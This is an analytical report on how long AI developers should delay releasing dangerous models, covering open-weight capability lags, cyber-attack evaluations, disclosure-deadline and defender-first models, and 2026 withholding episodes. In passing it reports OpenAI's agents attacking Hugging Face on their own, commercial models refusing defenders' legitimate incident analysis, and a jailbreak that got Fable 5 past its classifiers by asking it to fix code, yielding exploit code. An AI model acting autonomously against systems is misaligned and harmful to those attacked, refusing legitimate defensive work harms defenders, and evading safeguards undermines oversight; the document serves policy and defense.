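Withholding a dangerous model prevents harm only until someone else offers a substitute. Leading companies can match each other's models within a few weeks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability when it came out in November 2025, and 23 days later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7. But an open-weight model is a much better substitute for an attacker than a hosted one, because the rival can monitor and withdraw a hosted model. Most measurements of how long a lead lasts therefore compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose weights are kept private.

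### How Epoch AI measures the lag

A single benchmark, or standard test, is little use for comparing models over several years, because the best models soon score close to 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for every model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for every benchmark, from all the known results at once. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then roughly

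1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, for example, a model with an ECI of 130 would score 12 percent and one with an ECI of 150 would score 88 percent. Epoch AI can compare two models tested on different benchmarks because results from other models overlap across those benchmarks. It set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

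Epoch AI found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind, or 8 index points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To calculate the lag for each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better.

To decide whether a model was "not significantly better," Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these trials. An open model could therefore lose 94 times out of 100 and still qualify, and noisier scores make this easier. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average gap grew to six months.

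The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. The model scored 151.6, but the margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3, a range wider than the average gap between open and closed models. On the central estimates, it was slightly better than GPT-5, then eight months old, and slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The rise to four months is too small to establish a trend, especially because the earlier analysis averaged the gap over levels of capability and the later one over days.

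Individual waits varied far more than the averages. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024, whereas GPT-4 kept its lead over open models for about 14 months, until DeepSeek-V2 caught up. GPT-4 had also started far ahead, and Meta's Llama 2, released four months after it, still scored about 13 points lower. If that pattern holds generally, the most novel models get the longest head starts, which would favor a graduated rule. But GPT-4 is one case, from a time when few companies were publishing strong open models.

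The gap also grows by a day for every day without a better open model, then drops suddenly when one appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle" and puts it at five index points on September 1. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted a gap of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo.

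Mozilla, which favors open models, estimated the lag another way and got 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. This length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

All of these figures measure the age of closed models that open ones have already matched. A company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long rivals will take to match it, and nobody can measure that until the rivals have done so.

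### Why private tests show a longer lag

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a gap twice as long as Epoch AI did. In April, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, which performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 Pro matched models only two months old.

CAISI used a statistical model much like Epoch AI's, but its tests included two that developers could not easily train for. On a partly secret set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek V4 solved 46 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44 and 78 percent, but on one public set of mathematics problems they scored 97 and 100 percent. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.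 CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

A simpler method leads to the same conclusion without any index. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score on a benchmark and an open model passing the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them a little over four months later. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag in 2026 was roughly four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

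The likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers adjust their models until they do well on popular tests. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively, so its four-month estimate may be too short. Tests with secret questions may instead overstate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers it had set up itself, and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. It still found a gap of eight months, so faulty hosting can't be the whole explanation.

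### When the clock starts and stops

The measured lag starts when a closed model is released, or at least tested in public, so it excludes any time the company used the model privately. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag would be four months, although the company was ahead for seven. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, which puts the true frontier further ahead than its index shows.

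Withholding a model may also slow rivals down. Once a company sells access, rivals can study the model's answers or use them to train their own models. If the company keeps the model to itself, rivals have much less to copy, though they can still learn what to aim for from news of what it can do. They may therefore take longer to match a completely secret model than the lags measured for released models suggest.

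The measured lag ends when someone publishes an equivalent open-weight model, but not everyone can run that model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The list had no newer estimate at the end of October 2026. Puri found that the model size needed for a given test score fell tenfold in a year, which suggests that this delay has not grown much since then.

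The difference matters for misuse because someone who rents servers to run a large model leaves a payment record, and the cloud company can close the account. No one can cut off a person who runs a model on their own gaming computer in this way. So a withheld ability may reach well-funded attackers several months before it reaches everyone else.

### Catching up on dangerous skills

A general lag is a poor guide to the lag in any one skill. For instance, open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture. For release decisions, the most important lag at present is in the ability to attack computer systems.

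In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

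Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported Epoch AI's result for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on a separate cyber index. Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test how well a model can construct attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found open models closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in general ability, whereas Epoch AI found the reverse.

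| Measured by | Models and skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models, general ability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
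| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Even an average cyber score can hide a gap in the skill that matters most. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the AI race as "reset" overnight. A week later, the British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the model tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into attacks. It never managed the most serious kind, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

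American models still had a large lead over Kimi K3 in building attacks, although anyone who judged Kimi K3 by its web pages would have concluded that withholding a strong American model was now pointless. That lead was only partly reassuring. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable model. The simulated network had no defenders.

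A lead in one skill can shrink quickly too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. By the end of October, Epoch AI's researchers had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. That was a different task from the Chrome test, so the two results don't give an exact rate of progress, but they suggest that a company should not count on a rival's weakness lasting throughout a planned delay.

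AISI cautions that its figure of four to seven months may not apply to the strongest models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever recorded, and GLM-5.2 had matched only earlier models.

### The "adaptation buffer"

Even a lead of a few months may be useful if people use it to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from terrorists and other malicious users by tracking chips, securing weights and building in safeguards.

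Toner agrees that such people would misuse the models but thinks it is hopeless to keep a capability from them indefinitely. The first model that can help a novice attack a power grid may need a world-class computing cluster, but the computing power needed to match it falls so fast that a gaming laptop may be enough within a couple of years. Controls would therefore become more invasive while achieving less. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

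The alternative is to treat the first appearance as a warning. Operators of power grids and hospitals could strengthen their systems, software companies could build the newest models into their defenses, and governments could plan for recovery from a large attack. Toner suggests preparing for biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

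Toner supports modest delays in open release because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting people start preparing sooner. Secrecy therefore wastes some of that time, because if a company withholds a model without telling anyone what it can do, rivals continue to catch up while defenders don't know what to prepare for.

The buffer may still be too short. Toner accepts that several threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without anyone releasing a new model. Toner also limits the argument to misuse, because society has little experience of adapting to machines that might escape human control.

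A more basic objection is that a delay helps only if people use it to prepare. In the earlier example of three models, the ideal wait for the newest was eleven months, longer than any of the average lags above. If an open-weight equivalent arrives after four months of preparation, the total loss is 237 instead of the 300 from immediate release, a reduction about two thirds as large as the full wait would have brought. But if nobody prepares during those four months, the harm remains 300 and users also lose 40 units, so it would have been better to release the model at once.

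Defenders can do a lot of work and still leave part of the buffer unused. Some people argue that defenders will always be ahead because they have better models than attackers, but Toner only partly accepts this. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment illustrates the difficulty. The developers had already found the flaws and published the repairs, but users had not yet received the update. GLM-5.3 used the repairs to work out how to attack the old version. The defenders' work had not yet protected those users, and it could help attackers find the flaws.

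## How long should a delay last?

A delay protects people only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a substitute. The earlier example of three models left out this race by assuming that each month of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining harm. Two papers from 2026 model the race. Both build on the older software security problem of how long to keep a newly found flaw secret.

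### Deadlines for software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the program's vendor, because publishing it at once would let attackers use it before the vendor has written a patch. But keeping the flaw secret forever would give the vendor little reason to hurry, and attackers might find it on their own.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a deadline for how long a software flaw stays secret, and a vendor that then decides when to release a patch. Without a deadline, the vendor usually takes longer than is best for society. The best deadline is short enough to hurry the vendor but long enough to make a patch possible. A longer deadline doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves in the meantime, for instance by switching off the faulty feature,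 the deadline should be shorter still.

Software vendors do seem to respond to disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that publishing a flaw makes its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The industry settled on a norm of 90 days of secrecy, sometimes with 30 more. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on software flaws, studied 1,417 of the initiative's notices. Among the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to patch was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The typical patch therefore arrived shortly before the deadline, which suggests that vendors plan their work around it.

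Secrecy works only while nobody else finds the flaw, and rediscovery used to be fairly unlikely. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 percent of secretly held flaws each year. AI makes rediscovery much more likely. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. The maintainers of Linux now ask anyone who finds a flaw with a language model to treat it as already public.

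A company with a dangerous model faces the same trade-off on a larger scale. It can give the model to defenders first and to everyone else later. Many organizations, instead of one vendor, then have many flaws to repair, and attackers have to get hold of a comparable model instead of rediscovering a single flaw.

### How withholding can favor attackers

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four policies for a model that already exists. Under controlled access, people can use the model only through its developer. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model at once and the developer publishes the weights later. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with hardly any.

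The policies affect three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can try to get the same capability another way, by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign model. They can also strip the safeguards from open weights. Opportunistic attackers do harm only if it is easy, so removable safeguards still stop many of them. The third group is the many defenders, including volunteers who maintain free software and organizations with small security teams.

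If the company withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random time. The paper gives each group a constant rate λ (lambda), so a group still without a substitute has the same chance of finding one next week no matter how long it has waited. The average wait is 1/λ. In the paper's main example, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. Publishing the weights would have given both groups the model immediately, so withholding it delays defenders about four months longer on average than the attackers it is meant to stop.

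The chance that a group still has no substitute for the model after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). After one year, it is 39 percent for sophisticated attackers and 50 percent for defenders. Immediate release would have made a difference only to groups that still had no substitute, so if the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to defenders' abilities than to sophisticated attackers'. Opportunistic attackers rarely find substitutes, so release would give nearly all of them new abilities. On these figures, withholding the model delays opportunistic attackers most, defenders less, and sophisticated attackers least.

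Two incidents from 2026 show how this could happen. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the staff did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. In the other incident, Just Security reports, at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. We can't tell from these cases how often safeguards obstruct defenders or how often attackers get around restrictions. Small defenders may also lack the hardware to run open-weight models, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips for Kimi K3.

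The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. If defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected abilities after one year as to the defenders'. The result can also reverse if the model is much better at attack than at defense. For example, if attackers get five times as much use out of it as defenders do, release can help attackers more even when they would have found a substitute sooner.

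A company should not necessarily publish a model's weights just because withholding them favors sophisticated attackers. If opportunistic misuse or the permanent loss of control over the weights would be serious enough, controlled access is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, for example, withholding the weights can no longer affect what that state can do. But it may still be worthwhile if it prevents more harm by opportunists than defenders could have prevented with the model.

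### The chance that early defenders act in time

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before sophisticated attackers get a substitute and before the window closes. The chance of this is

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Here μ (mu) is the yearly rate at which the selected defenders turn access into working protection, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

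*Who Does Withholding Delay?* sets μ at 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. The table's first results column uses this rate and the paper's rate for attackers, λ = 0.95. The second column raises λ to 3, so attackers need four months on average. The third keeps λ at 3 and also doubles the defenders' rate.

| Length of window | Defenders 5 months, attackers 13 | Defenders 5 months, attackers 4 | Defenders 2.4 months, attackers 4 |
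|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 34% | 54% |
| 6 months | 60% | 43% | 61% |
| 1 year | 70% | 45% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 45% | 63% |

With slow attackers, extending the window from three months to a year raises the chance of success from 42 to 70 percent. With fast attackers, the chance rises only from 34 to 45 percent, and a longer window would not raise it further. Making defenders twice as fast achieves more in three months than any extension could. A company with money to spend on a delay should therefore probably spend some of it on helping people write and install patches.

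The faster rate for attackers is closer to recent experience. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months. In Anthropic's own comparison, which Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on browsers about as often as Mythos Preview, four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos. An individual attacker may wait more or less time than this lag between releases.

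The rate for defenders looks optimistic. At μ = 2.5, half of all defenders finish within about 101 days. Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records took roughly that long just to release a patch, which users still had to install. Lbath and colleagues also found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws that large search programs sent them in bulk. Some vendors are much faster. Chrome's median for outside reports in 2026 was 36 to 45 days.

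The formula covers only the defenders the company selects. In the paper's main example, their coverage of different programs and organizations is about half that of a public release. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that when a company with limited staff and expertise overlooks the software running a hospital or a power grid, people who never had a say suffer the consequences.

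### How much the best policy depends on the assumptions

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses its full model to score the four policies on the benefits of access, the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for weights that nobody can recall. In the main example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Publishing immediately with safeguards scores −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and publishing with hardly any safeguards −1.955. The paper considered only windows of up to two years, and it says that a result so close to this limit is not a recommendation.

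The paper then varied thirteen of the assumptions together over 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy won each time. It repeated the exercise with wider ranges for every assumption.

| Best policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, hardly any safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

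When the assumptions varied over narrower ranges, controlled access was the best policy in only 7.7 percent of combinations, compared with about a third over wider ranges. These percentages are shares of the combinations the analyst chose, not probabilities that a policy is right.

Controlled access was the best option 2.5 percent of the time when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. Faster sophisticated attackers had a smaller effect, reducing its share from 25.3 percent to 12.9 percent. Open weights with safeguards did best where many independent defenders could add a lot of protection. The benefits of public access mattered at least as much as the attackers' speed, although the debate about delay is mostly about speed.

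The model is much less useful for choosing a date. Of the defender-first window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01, while the typical margin across all policies was 0.227. In one region of near ties, the best window was either a few days or almost two years. The model also discounts the future heavily, so harm a year from now counts about 30 percent less than harm today. None of the 2,048 combinations varied this rate. With a lower rate, both the lasting harms and the lasting benefits of published weights would count for more.

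### Why giving both sides the same model barely helps defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the repairs and attacks as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab first chooses whether to release a new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some weeks early, or give it to neither. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds.

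The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. The attacker can then use that attack every week, though it does less damage as more users install the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

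The AI model that a player has determines the chance of completing each step in a given week. For Mythos Preview, the chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an attack, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. A step with a chance of *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so if both sides have Mythos, the attacker needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

while the defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks

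including one week to ship the patch. The table applies the same sums to other pairings. It leaves out attacks built from a patch.

| Defender has | Attacker has | Weeks until patch ships | Weeks until attack is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 35 | 39 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 |
| Mythos | Mythos | 10 | 7 |
| Mythos | Opus 4.6 | 10 | 12 |

Moving both the attacker and the defender from GPT-4o to Mythos makes both much faster, but the attacker goes from about four weeks behind the defender to three weeks ahead. Users still take nine weeks to install the patch, whichever model the defender has. If only the defender gets Mythos, the patch ships before the attack is ready.

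The full game leads to the same conclusion. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which counts damage and the cost of defensive work as losses, hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. When the defender has Mythos and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, welfare improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

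Withholding Mythos from both sides doesn't create this gap, because both stay at the same older level. In this game, holding back a finished model does little for software security unless some defenders get it. Early results from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defender-first program for Mythos, fit this prediction. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, while fixing reported flaws as quickly as before.

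Of the abilities Landolt and colleagues tested, the defender's speed at testing and writing patches had the largest effects on the damage, ahead of either side's speed at finding flaws. When users installed patches slowly, up to 21 percent of attacks came from studying a patch if there was one flaw, and up to 54 percent if there were two. Such attacks disappeared when all users installed the patch within a little over two weeks.

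### Whether a bigger jump justifies a longer delay

The lab in this game wants to reduce damage to the defender, but it loses 0.05 for every week it keeps the model from the attacker. For comparison, an attack on a flaw no user has patched does 1 unit of damage a week. Landolt and colleagues worked out the lab's best choice for four successive upgrades. Because they were unsure of the models' abilities, they drew 150 random sets of values for each upgrade. The table's second column gives the rise in the weekly chance of building an attack, and its last column compares attacks with those under an immediate public release.

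| Upgrade | Rise in attack-building | Draws where early access is best | Median window | Fewer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 0.03 | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 0.05 | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos | 0.12 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

Early access for defenders won in 80 to 95 percent of draws. It won most often for Mythos, which had by far the largest jump in offensive ability, and least often for Opus 4.6, which had the smallest. This supports scaling delay with novelty, because the case for some delay is strongest when a model adds most to what attackers can do.

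The upgrade from GPT-4o to o4-mini called for a delay twice as long as the one for the upgrade to Mythos, although the jump was much smaller. This is probably because defenders work more slowly with weaker models. At the paper's rates, a defender takes 21 weeks to ship a patch with o4-mini and 10 weeks with Mythos. In a separate test that kept the starting level fixed, Landolt and colleagues found that larger jumps lengthened the best delay. A bigger jump therefore calls for more time, but a better model also lets defenders get more done each week. A rule that adds months for every new generation accounts only for the first effect.

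The 12-week figure also assumes only one flaw. With two, the best window for Mythos doubles to 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, the defender gains 3.48 units and the lab loses 1.2, for a net gain of 2.28. But the game becomes too complex to compute with more than three flaws, and Mythos found thousands. Landolt and colleagues accept that their model identifies a strategy, not a precise length of time.

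The attacker in their game also never finds a substitute during the window. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* focuses on the possibility that one does. If sophisticated attackers take four months on average to find a substitute, and their chance of finding one stays constant over time, there is a 75 percent chance that they will have one before a 24-week window ends, and about a 50 percent chance for a 12-week window. In many cases the later weeks would then protect defenders only from opportunistic attackers, whom the game doesn't include.

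### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured most of the inputs to these models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls its inputs illustrative and lists six missing quantities, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into protection, and how much harm would come from attackers who depend on easy public access. Its ranking of the four policies depends on the values chosen for the inputs, though its general results do not.

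Landolt and colleagues got their weekly chances by having a language model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts. They gave it benchmark results and developers' documents, then asked each "expert" for estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) developed this method in *Scalable Delphi* and tested it on questions with known answers. Panels of this kind predicted how AI systems would score on three security benchmarks, and their predictions correlated closely with the real scores (0.91 to 0.98).

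The method is less reliable for estimating uncertainty. The experts' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases. On one benchmark, the largest error came when a system was better than any the panel had seen, as a new frontier model often is. Benchmark scores are also easier to check than weekly chances of success in a real contest, for which no correct answer exists.

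The figure of 80 to 95 percent is less reliable because all five experts were the same language model. Landolt and colleagues based their random draws on how much the experts disagreed, but the experts probably shared some of the same mistakes, so their disagreement understates how wrong the estimates could be.

Public records provide a partial check on the game. Once a defender with Mythos has found a flaw, the game allows an average of about seven weeks to write, test and ship the patch. The median in the Zero Day Initiative's records is 14 to 17 weeks, so real defenders may need longer windows than the game suggests. But real attackers may also be slower than those in the game. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack had not noticeably shortened by 2026, although AI models had built attacks from patches within hours. Attackers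 may not yet be using these models widely, or the records may be missing some of their attacks.

The cost of delay is just as uncertain. Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one that made the length of the window an interesting question. Early access for defenders remained best at every value they tried, but a higher cost shortened the window.

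### Hazards that don't fit the race

Both models suit software because defenders can use the same AI as attackers and can release a fix within months. Biological weapons are a harder case. Suppose stockpiling and developing vaccines takes five years on average, and attackers get a substitute after about 13 months. The formula for a defender-first window then gives at most a 17 percent chance of success, however long the window lasts. A company would need a different reason to delay an AI model that could help attackers make biological weapons, for example that few attackers could get a substitute at all.

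Some harms occur in ordinary use, without an attacker. GPT-4o's flattery was one example, and giving security firms the update first would not have helped the people it encouraged to make impulsive decisions. When a delay is meant to catch this kind of harm, its best length depends on how quickly a trial reveals the problem.

The two papers apply even less well to loss of control, because both treat the AI as a tool that does what its user wants. If a model might attack other systems on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, giving it to more defenders creates more chances for it to go wrong. A delay would then have to last until researchers understand the model well enough to trust it, and neither paper estimates how long that takes.

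### Fixed dates and milestones

Because the right number of weeks is uncertain, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying the end of a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches, the number of systems protected and support for organizations that cannot repair their software alone. It also recommends that companies review the decision when something important changes, for example if a foreign developer publishes equivalent weights, running a substitute becomes much cheaper, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised.

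A delay that ends only when milestones are met could last too long. Arora and colleagues found that a vendor left to itself patches too slowly. A defender who knows that the delay will last until the work is done also has less reason to finish. The company may not mind, since it can keep selling controlled access during the delay. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard may instead publish it too early.

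A company could reduce both problems by announcing a final date and ending the delay sooner if defenders finish their repairs or an equivalent model appears. It could still allow one short extension if repairs are nearly ready, as the software industry sometimes adds 30 days to its usual 90-day delay.

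## What happened when the strongest models of 2026 were held back?

Between April and July 2026, the public had to wait for several of the most capable models. Anthropic chose to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, the US government then made Anthropic withdraw two newer models, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These episodes are the closest thing to a trial of giving defenders access first, though nobody designed them as one.

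### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a program that gives the model to people who protect important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some who would not be careful, to reach the same level soon, and it wanted defenders to start repairs first.

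The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play and convert video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. It improved most over earlier models at building attacks. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. AISLE's test of cheap models did not cover building attacks.

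Eleven outside organizations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On June 2, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The expanded program would reach at most about one in a thousand of them.

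Some commenters quoted by InfoQ doubted the official reason for the restriction. They suspected that the model was too expensive to offer widely, or that Anthropic was repeating the publicity around GPT-2. Cost may have played a part, since Mythos Preview was priced at $25 per million input tokens and its successor at $10 two months later. But if cost had been the only concern, Anthropic would have had little reason to give away so much free use. The Firefox results were also a good reason for caution, whatever Anthropic's other motives.

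### One model in two forms

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On June 9 it launched a successor in two versions, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for requests or answers that look like dangerous cyber work. When they flag one, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead of Fable 5. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who found a small gap in them would usually reach only harmless material. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that at least 95 percent of early sessions ran entirely on Fable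 5.

This greatly reduces the downside of caution. The public waited nine weeks after the April announcement for a model of this class and got nearly all of its abilities, while the most dangerous ones stayed with vetted users. But this depends on the safeguards holding, and a week before the launch Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. That is hard to reconcile with the launch date, though testers had been attacking Fable 5's safeguards for weeks by then, and the company may have been waiting for their results.

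### The export-control directive

Fable 5 was public for three days. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to point out flaws in software, essentially by asking it to read code and fix whatever was wrong. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

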